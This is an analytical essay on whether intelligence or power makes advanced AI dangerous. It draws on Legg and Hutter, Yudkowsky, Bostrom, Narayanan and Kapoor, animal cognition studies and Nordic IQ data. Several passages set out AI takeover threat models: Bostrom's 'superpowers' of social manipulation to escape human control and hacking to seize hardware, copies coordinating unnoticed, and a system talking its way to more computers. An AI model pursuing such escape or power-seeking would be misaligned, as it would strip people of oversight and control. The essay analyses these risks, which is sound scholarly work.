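# Intelligence or power: two accounts of what makes advanced AI dangerous

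## The dispute, and what "intelligence" and "power" mean

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about what would make very capable AI systems dangerous. Some point to intelligence, because a machine much smarter than people could take control away from them. Others think power comes mostly from position, resources and institutions, so they worry more about who owns and commands the machines. Much of this disagreement depends on what "intelligence" and "power" mean.

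In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is. He gave a stock answer: the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point and extended it to Stalin, who by the same definition would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Hardly anyone believes that, and no one pictures superintelligence (a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) as a more extreme version of Stalin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power without noticing.

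### The two accounts

On the intelligence account, the danger from advanced AI depends much more on how well a system thinks than on where it starts. Capability here means what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. As capability grows, on this view, AI systems will plan and invent better than people, and a misaligned system, one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend, could use that advantage to seize control from humanity. Writers on the subject call this outcome AI takeover, and some of them think it could be close. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He puts the chance at one in three that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also argues that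 a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still develop abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it.

Defenders of the power account hold that power comes from authority, trust, money and control of organisations, not from intelligence alone, and that a clever system without these is in much the same position as a clever person without them. On this view, the danger comes from the people, firms and states that can use AI to extend their existing power, and from the pressures under which they use it. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and prefers that picture to one of a single AI outthinking the world. The most developed statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment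 Institute in 2025. They argue that power, not intelligence, is the property that matters for analysing AI's effects. By October 2026 the idea had reached a large general audience through an interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

Two people could agree on every forecast of what AI will be able to do and still disagree about the danger. Some defenders of the power account expect AI to become extremely capable soon. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that he expects superintelligence by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor think that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea, and they expect AI to change the economy over decades, but they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They break the worry about AI into two steps, in which growing capability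 gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They say that people who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and so focus on alignment, which means trying to ensure that even a very powerful system would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from acquiring the power.

### What "intelligence" could mean

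The most familiar sense of "intelligence" is what psychologists measure with tests. The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 out of thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and the results predicted how well children did at school. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, which he called *g*. An IQ score estimates something close to *g* and ranks a person against others, with the average set at 100.

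That last feature makes IQ awkward for machines. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the field of competitors changes with every advance in technology, so a score relative to the other machines would keep shifting. Still, people often have something like this sense in mind when they call an AI system smart because it does well on exams and mathematics problems. Patel also turns to it after giving up his stock answer, suggesting that intelligence might be skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. By that definition, the most powerful people plainly aren't the most intelligent. Patel guesses, without offering figures, that extreme power might correlate even more weakly with this skill than with height.

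Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any agent at all. They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for the common core, and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is almost word for word what Patel said before he got into trouble. But Legg and Hutter went on to turn it into mathematics, and the mathematical version behaves quite differently from the slogan:

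$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, formally a rule that selects the next action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that returns a new observation and a reward after each action. The rewards define the goal, so each environment has its own goal. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2 to the power of −*K*(μ) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of the weighted rewards over all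 the environments.

So Υ is a kind of average over environments, with simple ones counting most. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, collects nearly all the available reward in the chess environment and next to nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that it would rank below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg (2011) looked into approximating Υ well enough to build a practical test.

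The formula resolves the Stalin puzzle, at least in theory. An office, an army and a secret police are all part of μ, the environment, and not part of π. Stalin's performance in the Kremlin is only one term in an enormous sum. To score Stalin himself, you would have to put him in all the other environments too, including the many in which nobody obeys him, and his career tells us very little about how he would do in those.

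Legg and Hutter also use a game to separate intelligence from success in a single environment. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one by one, asking "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying "Yes" and loses it by saying "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say "Yes", but the questioner, as planned from the start, shoots anyone who does so on that note. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" and live. "Yes" was still the intelligent choice, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about animals, noting that if survival or number of offspring measured intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

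Because the measure is so general, a high score doesn't guarantee success in any particular complex environment. Suppose the shortest description of an environment takes 100 bits. Its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an agent could fail there completely with no visible effect on its score. Human politics surely takes far more than 100 bits to describe. Legg and Hutter claim only that a very high scorer must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Even a proof that an AI system had enormous universal intelligence would not, by itself, show that the system could take over our world.

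A third way of defining intelligence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most influential writers on the danger of AI. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the idea that an agent steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. Yudkowsky measures this steering by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got. A smaller fraction means more "optimization power", which he expresses in bits as the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction. An agent that achieves a one-in-1,024 outcome has exerted 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20.

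The economist Robin Hanson replied almost at once that he could not see what distinguished this from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Patel raised the same puzzle some eighteen years later. Yudkowsky answered Hanson that intelligence is *efficient* optimisation across many domains, so the resources an agent uses count against it. By this definition, a dictator who uses the whole machinery of a state to get his way shows less intelligence than someone who could do the same with a typewriter.

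Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, admits that it is naive to simply divide the bits a mind achieves by the resources it uses. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, yet the second mind may well be better designed. He can still say that, of two minds with the same resources, the one that does better is more intelligent, but some pairs of minds may have no ranking. This modest result is enough for most of the dispute about AI, where intelligence means how well an agent achieves goals across many situations, *from a given starting position and with given resources*.

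### What "power" could mean

For Narayanan and Kapoor, power is the ability to modify one's environment. A farmer with an excavator has more of it than a farmer with a spade, even if the two are equally intelligent. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to knowledge, tools and technology, though this leaves open whether intelligence deserves credit for the tools. More fully, an agent's power is what it can bring about from the position it actually holds, including its resources, rights and allies. To compare two agents' power, you leave each in its own position, whereas to compare their intelligence, you give them the same starting position.

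Political scientists have mostly studied a narrower kind of power, that of people over other people. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In one of his examples, drivers turn right when a police officer waves them that way, but would ignore an ordinary bystander who made the same gesture. Dahl measured power as the difference between two probabilities. If 95 per cent of drivers turn when the officer signals, and 5 per cent would have turned anyway, the officer's power over them in this matter is 0.90.

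Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that Dahl had described only the most visible of power's three dimensions, in which people disagree openly and one side wins. For example, a manager orders the staff to work on Saturday, and they object but come in. People also exercise power by keeping an issue from being raised. A committee chair who keeps pay off the agenda can't lose a vote on it. Finally, people exercise power by shaping what others want, as when a firm teaches its employees to take pride in unpaid overtime, so that it never occurs to them to complain.

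The last kind is the hardest to detect because the people subject to it don't resist, and someone focused on coups and cyberattacks would miss it. An AI system that filters the news or advises on purchases could affect what people see and want without giving any orders. The two accounts disagree about, among other things, whether that power belongs to the system or to the company that tunes it.

### How to win the argument by definition

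These definitions make it easier to see the risk of circular reasoning in Patel's conversation. If intelligence means success at getting what you want in your actual circumstances, then "intelligence confers power" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. He looks like a counterexample, but a defender of the claim could always answer that he must have lacked real intelligence.

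In practice the mistake is usually subtler: the writer changes the definition partway through the argument. A writer points to AI systems' results in mathematics and programming, concludes that superintelligence is coming, and then infers that a superintelligent system would get whatever it wanted, because intelligence means achieving goals. The results support a claim about reasoning, but the conclusion depends on the success sense of the word. The writer still needs to argue that better reasoning would bring that success, and using the same word for both makes the missing step easy to overlook.

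Defenders of the power account can make the same mistake in reverse by defining intelligence too narrowly. If intelligence is only the rotating of shapes, it isn't power, but that definition leaves out persuasion, planning and judging character, all of which an AI system might be good at. Patel recognizes this and grants that whatever skills and drives Trump has could exist in a digital mind. He claims only that developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that this sort of improvement does not correlate strongly with power. That claim is empirical and could turn out to be wrong.

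Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is any useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. This is nearly guaranteed to be true as long as the AI does what those people want, because they can do whatever it can do by asking it. The comparison breaks down if the AI stops doing what they want, which is the case the intelligence account is about.

### A version that could be false

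The claim has content only if intelligence and position can vary separately. Hanson's side of the 2008 exchange, which Yudkowsky quotes, suggests how. An economist would use a production function, which relates output to several inputs, to work out how much output rises when one input rises and the others stay fixed. Let *P*(*i*, *s*, *t*) be what an agent of intelligence *i* can bring about within time *t*, starting from position *s*. The intelligence account claims that the returns to intelligence are large, meaning that **raising an agent's intelligence, with its starting position fixed, greatly raises what it can bring about.**

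This could be false. *P* might climb for a while and then flatten out because thinking can't remove the remaining obstacles. It might also be steep from some positions and flat from others. Evidence about people can only partly settle the question, since people differ from one another by much less than the gap that concerns the intelligence account. Yudkowsky makes this point about data on what employers pay for a higher IQ by asking, "how much would you pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund?"

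AI systems can be copied, so we have to decide whether copies count as intelligence or as resources. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, argued that thousands of near-identical copies of a very capable model could pursue common goals in ways that humans would struggle to prevent or even notice. It seems right to count the copies a system starts with as resources, because they run on computers that somebody has to supply. If they counted as intelligence, "starting position" would no longer hold anything fixed. But if a system starts with one computer and earns, steals or talks its way to a thousand, it has produced the extra copies itself, and they count in favour of the claim.

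How the claim applies to Stalin depends on the date at which we fix his position. By 1937 he ruled the Soviet Union, and much of what he could bring about came with the job; a duller man in the same office could presumably have signed the same orders. But if we start in 1899, when he left a seminary in Tiflis with no money and no important connections, his whole rise counts as something he brought about. Cunning must have played a part in that rise, but so did ruthlessness, luck and his rivals' mistakes, and one career can't show how much each contributed. Finding out would require comparing a few hundred seminarians with the same start and different abilities. Stalin is therefore poor evidence for either account, though his case does show why the power someone ends up with is a bad measure of the intelligence they started with.

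Another example is a brilliant prisoner alone in a sealed cell, with no letters or visitors. Making her more intelligent changes nothing outside the walls, so *P* is flat. If she is then allowed a lawyer, a correspondent and a talkative guard, extra intelligence may help her win an appeal, publish, or persuade the guard to leave a door open. Someone who holds the power account will say that the cell made all the difference. Someone who holds the intelligence account will answer that AI systems rarely sit in sealed cells, since companies earn money by connecting them to email, code and customers, and that a mind much better than ours would find more ways out than we can think of. Neither reply settles the matter. It would help to know which positions AI systems occupy and how steeply *P* rises with further intelligence in those positions. One direct test would be to give a weaker and a stronger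 model the same accounts, budget and permissions, and compare what each brings about.

### Can it, would it, and who else gains?

Even the testable claim covers only part of the dispute about intelligence and power. It concerns ability, meaning whether an AI system can gain power, given where it starts. Whether a system would try depends on its goals and on whether power would serve them, and researchers have formal definitions of power for artificial agents that bear on this. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the other. Christiano's one-in-three estimate, as Patel reports it, is about ability, since it concerns a system powerful enough to overthrow the government. His fear that such a system might act against people rests on a separate judgement, that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence.

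The third question is *who else gains power through AI*, and answering the other two doesn't settle it. Even if AI systems never wanted anything for themselves and always did as they were told, a ruler or a company could use them to escape everyone else's control, and the systems' obedience would make that easier. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this point while discussing accidents. They imagine a company so large that a failure of its AI could cause civilisation to collapse, and they conclude that such a concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the possibility of the accident.

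## The argument from human dominance over other animals

The best-known argument for the intelligence account begins with animals. People can't outrun a leopard or outwrestle a chimpanzee, yet people decide how much forest leopards and chimpanzees have left to live in. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans dominate the other species.
2. They do so because they are more intelligent.
3. AI systems may one day exceed humans in intelligence about as much as humans exceed the other apes.
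4. So AI systems may one day dominate humans.

In *Superintelligence* (2016; first published in 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes humans' dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. He points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. This suggests a definition of dominance, in which A dominates B when what happens to B depends more on A than on B. In this sense, the first premise holds for gorillas and most other large animals, though people have had much less success controlling rats and mosquitoes. The argument is still in use. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the first chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Humanity's Special Power".

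The argument has an advantage over arguments from dictators, because early humans and other apes started with roughly equal power. None of them had money, guns or political office. The species comparison therefore seems to be the right kind of evidence about the returns to intelligence. The comparison is imperfect, though, because humans became dominant as a species, not as individuals, and over hundreds of thousands of years.

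### Guns, money and charisma

Yudkowsky gave a vivid version of the argument in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He asks the reader to picture the Earth five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, prey had shells, horns and venom, and neither side was winning. Human ancestors, whom he calls "Squishy Things", had no armour, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. Their descendants learned to cut stone and eventually to edit DNA. An observer would have expected neither, since cutting stone seemed to require steel and they had none. Yudkowsky then asks why an AI should need a programmer to build it a robot body before it can do anything interesting over the internet.

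Yudkowsky also answers several common objections. When people say that success takes more than intelligence, he replies that they talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". Others say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where an AI would get money. He replies that guns and money did not exist until people invented them. Since charisma, guns and money all come from minds, he thinks it makes no sense to set them against intelligence as rival sources of power.

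The argument from human dominance works well against anyone who thinks of intelligence as skill at exams, but it tells us less about a new AI system. Human minds did produce guns and money, but it took a great many of them a long time, and an AI that starts with neither has to deal with people who already have both. As Yudkowsky himself says, money exists because people continue to believe in it, and bees won't sell you honey for an electronic transfer. An AI's money is likewise useful only if people accept it. A defender of the argument can rightly answer that beekeepers get the honey anyway, but then we need to know which abilities would let an AI system get what it wants from people without their agreement.

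Bostrom tried to list them in his sixth chapter. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives six "superpowers" that would matter for a system trying to take control:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure
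- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, to earn money for all of the above

A system wouldn't have to start with all six abilities. One that was very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. This partly answers the objection that power takes more than cleverness, since Bostrom treats persuasion and business as things a machine could learn.

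But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that outclasses every individual hacker has no hacking superpower if the world's security engineers, using their own software, can together keep it out. A system with several superpowers could very probably take over, but that's because the definition already puts it ahead of everyone else combined. Bostrom still has to show that rising intelligence would give a system superpowers. He opens the chapter by comparing humans with other animals, so his argument depends a good deal on whether that comparison is sound.

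### Was it intelligence?

The timeline of human history is a problem for the second premise. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, and much of our present power over other species is only a few centuries old. If intelligence alone confers dominance, it took a very long time to do so. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding argues that the great leap unfolded gradually from the first humans onwards, rather than soon after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He says it is still accelerating and owes as much to cultural evolution as to biology. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and suggest that modern humans are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with humans who lived before technology.

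Early humans already differed from other apes in some important way long before farming began. As one member of the reading group pointed out, Palaeolithic people spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never did. But differences in brains can't explain most of the gap between a band of foragers and a modern state.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates this with two people. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an ordinary twenty-first-century American. Alice might spend a whole day fetching a pot of water. Bob can order drinks from other continents, as well as furniture and electronics, and look up almost anything. Much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but very little of that intelligence was his own. It came from Alice and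 everyone who lived between them, who shared and saved what they learned. Grace thinks a single human-level mind without a society gets you "nearly nothing".

Bostrom's own chapter supports the critics on one point. He asks what abilities an agent would need to take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about catastrophic risks, internally united and free of opponents. He concludes that human intelligence would already be enough, so on his account humanity is held back mainly by a lack of patience and unity.

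Psychologists have tried to measure more directly what separates human minds from those of other apes. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared two explanations of the difference. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans specialise in learning from other people, children too young for school should do about as well as apes on physical problems but much better on social ones.

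Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each participant took three to five hours to complete the tasks, over several days. In the physical tasks, participants tracked hidden rewards, compared quantities or used a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, they copied a solution they had just watched, followed someone's gaze or worked out what a person was trying to do. The scores below are percentages of correct responses.

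| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding intentions | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Chimpanzees did as well as the children on physical problems overall and were far better at using the stick, but they learned almost nothing from a demonstration. This fits the cultural explanation well. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills, which is close to what Grace says about Alice.

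The noise task is harder to fit in because it is a physical task and the children clearly won it. They also won two other physical tasks that required a judgement about causes before acting. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore be especially good at understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

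Another reason for caution is that humans designed and administered the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that, in earlier studies using the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a human or another ape. Chimpanzees have also since done better at mind-reading than researchers used to think possible, according to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a 2020 review. They look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object is hidden, even though they know it has gone.

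Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also performed about as well as great apes on a similar set of tests. If these tests barely distinguish baboons or ravens from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weaker evidence of similar intelligence than it first appears. The chimpanzees in that comparison were also ten years old on average, so the tie does not show how they would compare with human adults.

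### What culture needs

Even if accumulated knowledge explains most of human dominance over other animals, humans still had to accumulate it. Chimpanzees have had just as long and have barely begun. Defenders of the species argument can therefore say that culture is just how better minds gained their power.

This defends part of the second premise, but perhaps not the part about *general* intelligence. One contributor to the Bostrom reading group asked why we should credit general intelligence when the decisive change might have been a narrower improvement in storing and communicating information. Another listed the leading candidates from the scientific literature: the ability to handle symbols, to nest one idea inside another, and to share goals with others.

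The two kinds of ability may well have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. The researchers tested zoo animals so that both species had similar surroundings, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from each other also evolve to be better at working things out alone, though a comparison of two species can't establish it.

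Joseph Henrich, a psychologist who studies cultural evolution, attributes human dominance mostly to the size of our groups. For making complex tools, he said in a Nature article that History News Network excerpted, "it's better to be social than smart". He was commenting on an experiment he ran with Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, which *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes. Chains of people learned difficult skills such as tying complex knots, with each newcomer learning from one predecessor in some chains and from five in others. The chains with five teachers ended up markedly more skilled. Maxime Derex and colleagues found something similar in the same year. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes how 366 students drew arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game over 15 rounds, in groups of 2 to 16. Larger groups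 produced better designs.

A later experiment complicates this. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes. Most belonged to chains of eight "generations" and looked at one, two or four planes from the previous generation before building their own. Others worked alone and built eight planes in a row. Over the eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the chains where students saw one plane, about the same as the 1.38 metres gained by people working alone. It rose by only 0.22 metres where they saw two planes, and fell by 0.23 metres where they saw four. The larger groups had better planes to copy at the start, but didn't copy them well.

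Fay and colleagues suspect that working memory, which holds only about four pieces of information at a time, explains the difference. In the 2013 experiments, people could pick out the most successful teacher and ignore the rest. The plane builders had to look at every plane they were shown, and the more they saw, the less closely their own resembled any of them. If that's right, a bigger population helps only when its members can sort through what it offers, so how much people gain from culture depends partly on the individual mind after all. A learner that could keep forty planes in mind would presumably have gained from seeing forty.

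*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 study, points in a similar direction. Lone learners who each had as much time as all the members of a group combined greatly outperformed the group. Part of what culture does for people seems to be linking many short careers, each of which begins with relearning what the last person knew. The laboratory tasks took only minutes, so the result can't safely be applied to long processes such as the development of metallurgy. But it suggests that a mind that never had to start again might need less from culture.

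Unlike Alice, AI systems start with much of what Bob inherited, because developers train them on a large part of what humanity has written down. Developers can also copy a trained model exactly, so every copy has what the model learned in training without being taught individually. What a running copy learns later reaches the others only if someone saves it, for example in shared notes or through further training. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than humans at extracting information from the common stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other. The cultural explanation began as an objection to the species argument, but it may leave AI in an even better position than the original argument did.

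She adds two qualifications. First, some knowledge isn't in the written record. People pick up habits by living among others, and a factory contains its designers' ideas even if its owner couldn't explain them. Second, much of Bob's power depends on his being a citizen, an employee and a customer, which other people might not allow an AI system to be.

Grace also thinks that people confuse what one mind can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, did not drastically shorten it. A system somewhat smarter than von Neumann shouldn't be able to outdo the whole project alone, but a hundred thousand such systems might. Whether they could depends on how many copies someone can run and how well they work together, and we can't learn either from the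 comparison with apes.

### Why elephants don't rule mice

If more intelligence always brought more power, we should see it elsewhere in nature. In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in the reading group's guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than they did in producing us, yet the earlier growth had no comparable effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligent computer to be to us as we are to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse. Grace similarly notes that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but don't rule them or obviously control their surroundings any better.

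The usual answer is that there is a threshold of intelligence above which discoveries accumulate across generations. An animal below the threshold gains only a little from being cleverer, because whatever it works out dies with it. This explains why elephants never became dominant and why farming took so long to appear. I think it is the most plausible reading of the evidence about animals, though it is a reconstruction of something that happened only once.

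The threshold creates a problem for the species argument, however, because humans have already crossed it. In an online discussion, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one participant thought it very likely that AI systems will pass on and build up knowledge much better than we do, but doubted that this would matter as much as the difference between doing it at all, like us, and hardly doing it, like chimpanzees. There could be a second threshold above us, with consequences as large as the first. The history of animals can't show whether there is one, because no animal has crossed it.

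### Smarter by how much?

The third premise is that AI may exceed us as we exceed apes, which some critics consider meaningless. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He invites the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale, but nobody has a measurement that could rank them. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in other ways. Kelly sees minds as combinations of many separate abilities, and he expects AI systems to be strange new combinations, better than us at some things and worse at others. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the familiar chart that places mice, chimpanzees,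 humans and AI along one line.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their favourite answer is a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size isn't well defined either. It isn't clear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if we go by weight, or whether a human standing on a train is larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Alexander and his colleagues think intelligence works the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and you couldn't predict much about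 Mozart or the shrew without knowing that.

The parody defeats the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because a comparison can be vague in the middle and clear at the extremes. But Mozart and the shrew show only that we can rank two minds when they are far enough apart. The parody doesn't show that AI will reach the extremes, and it doesn't answer a narrower version of the criticism. The third premise is that the gap between AI and humans may be *about as large as* the gap between humans and apes. Comparing two gaps, unlike ranking two minds, requires a scale with units, which nobody has.

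If a defender measures the gap by its effects, so that AI counts as far enough ahead once it could do to us what we did to the gorillas, the third premise already contains the conclusion. The defender would do better to claim only that AI systems may become much better than people at most of the abilities that matter for gaining power. This claim doesn't need a single scale, and the squirrel is no objection to it. It is also compatible with Kelly's prediction that no one system will do everything better than we do. He observes that machines as a class beat humans at every physical feat, although no single machine does. A collection of specialised AI systems could surpass people in the same way.

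Kelly also argues that intelligence is probably finite, since every physical quantity we know of is, and asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the limit. Alexander and his colleagues, answering a similar point about how much data a learner needs, see no reason to expect any limit to be at the human level, especially since people differ so widely. It would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the maximum. But the limit can differ between tasks. Even a far more intelligent opponent can't beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and a far better mind might not forecast the weather much further ahead than we can. Narayanan and Kapoor think that relatively few real-world tasks leave AI as much room to outperform humans as chess did.

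Grace is unsure how much room for improvement there is in general, but expects plenty in competitive tasks, where success depends on being better than your opponent. Improvement in these tasks keeps helping for as long as the opponent keeps improving too. Strategy, hacking and persuasion are all somewhat like this. Vinding gives one reason to think humans would be less helpless in such a contest than chimpanzees are against us. Chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, whereas we have the concepts to understand any future intelligence in physical and computational terms. That may help people build safeguards in advance, but it helps much less once a contest has begun, just as knowing how a chess program works does little to help a player beat it.

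## Whether smarter people and societies hold more power

One advantage of evidence about people over evidence about animals is that some countries tested millions of people before they had any power. For decades, Sweden, Finland and Norway drafted most young men and gave them a reasoning test, and government registers show what those men later earned and which jobs they held. Testing the returns to intelligence requires early scores like these. But they cover only men, and income and jobs are rough measures of power.

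### Earners, politicians and chief executives

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Over most of the range, men who earned more had scored higher. Above about €60,000 a year, scores levelled off at one standard deviation above the average, equivalent to an IQ of 115 and higher than about 84 per cent of people. The top 1 per cent of earners had scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Job prestige followed a similar pattern. According to Linköping University (2023), where some of the work took place, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability.

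Luck could produce a curve like this. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* traces the idea to a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. Their simulated workers go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. Luck can't add much to the already excellent records of highly skilled workers, who are rare. Moderately skilled workers are common enough that a fair number reach the top through early luck, and they outnumber the exceptional workers there.

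The plateau in the Swedish data doesn't appear in Finland. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö ran the same analysis on Finnish conscripts, with up to 336,000 men in the strictest sample. The Finnish and Swedish curves look almost identical below the top tenth of earners, but the Finnish curve gets steeper within the top tenth. Terviö wondered whether the two countries count business owners' income differently, or whether some future high earners in Sweden hadn't taken the test seriously, but he called the difference a mystery. He, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They found that the top 1 per cent of earners scored a standard deviation above median earners, and that hardly any of them had very low scores. The economist Tyler Cowen publicised the result in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more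 at the very top* (2024).

So the plateau is only weak evidence that intelligence stops mattering near the top. Still, the elite in these countries is not made up of geniuses. In Finland, the average man in the top 1 per cent of earners had scored at about the 80th percentile on intelligence tests.

Political office is closer to the kind of power in dispute. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, with test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors averaged 0.68 standard deviations above the population mean, and members of parliament about 0.84. The higher average for members of parliament is odd, because Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential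 than an ordinary member of parliament.

Family background can't account for most of the gap in cognitive scores between politicians and the general population. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether privileged families produce both high scores and political careers by comparing politicians with their own siblings. The gap between siblings was still 70 per cent as large as the gap with the general population.

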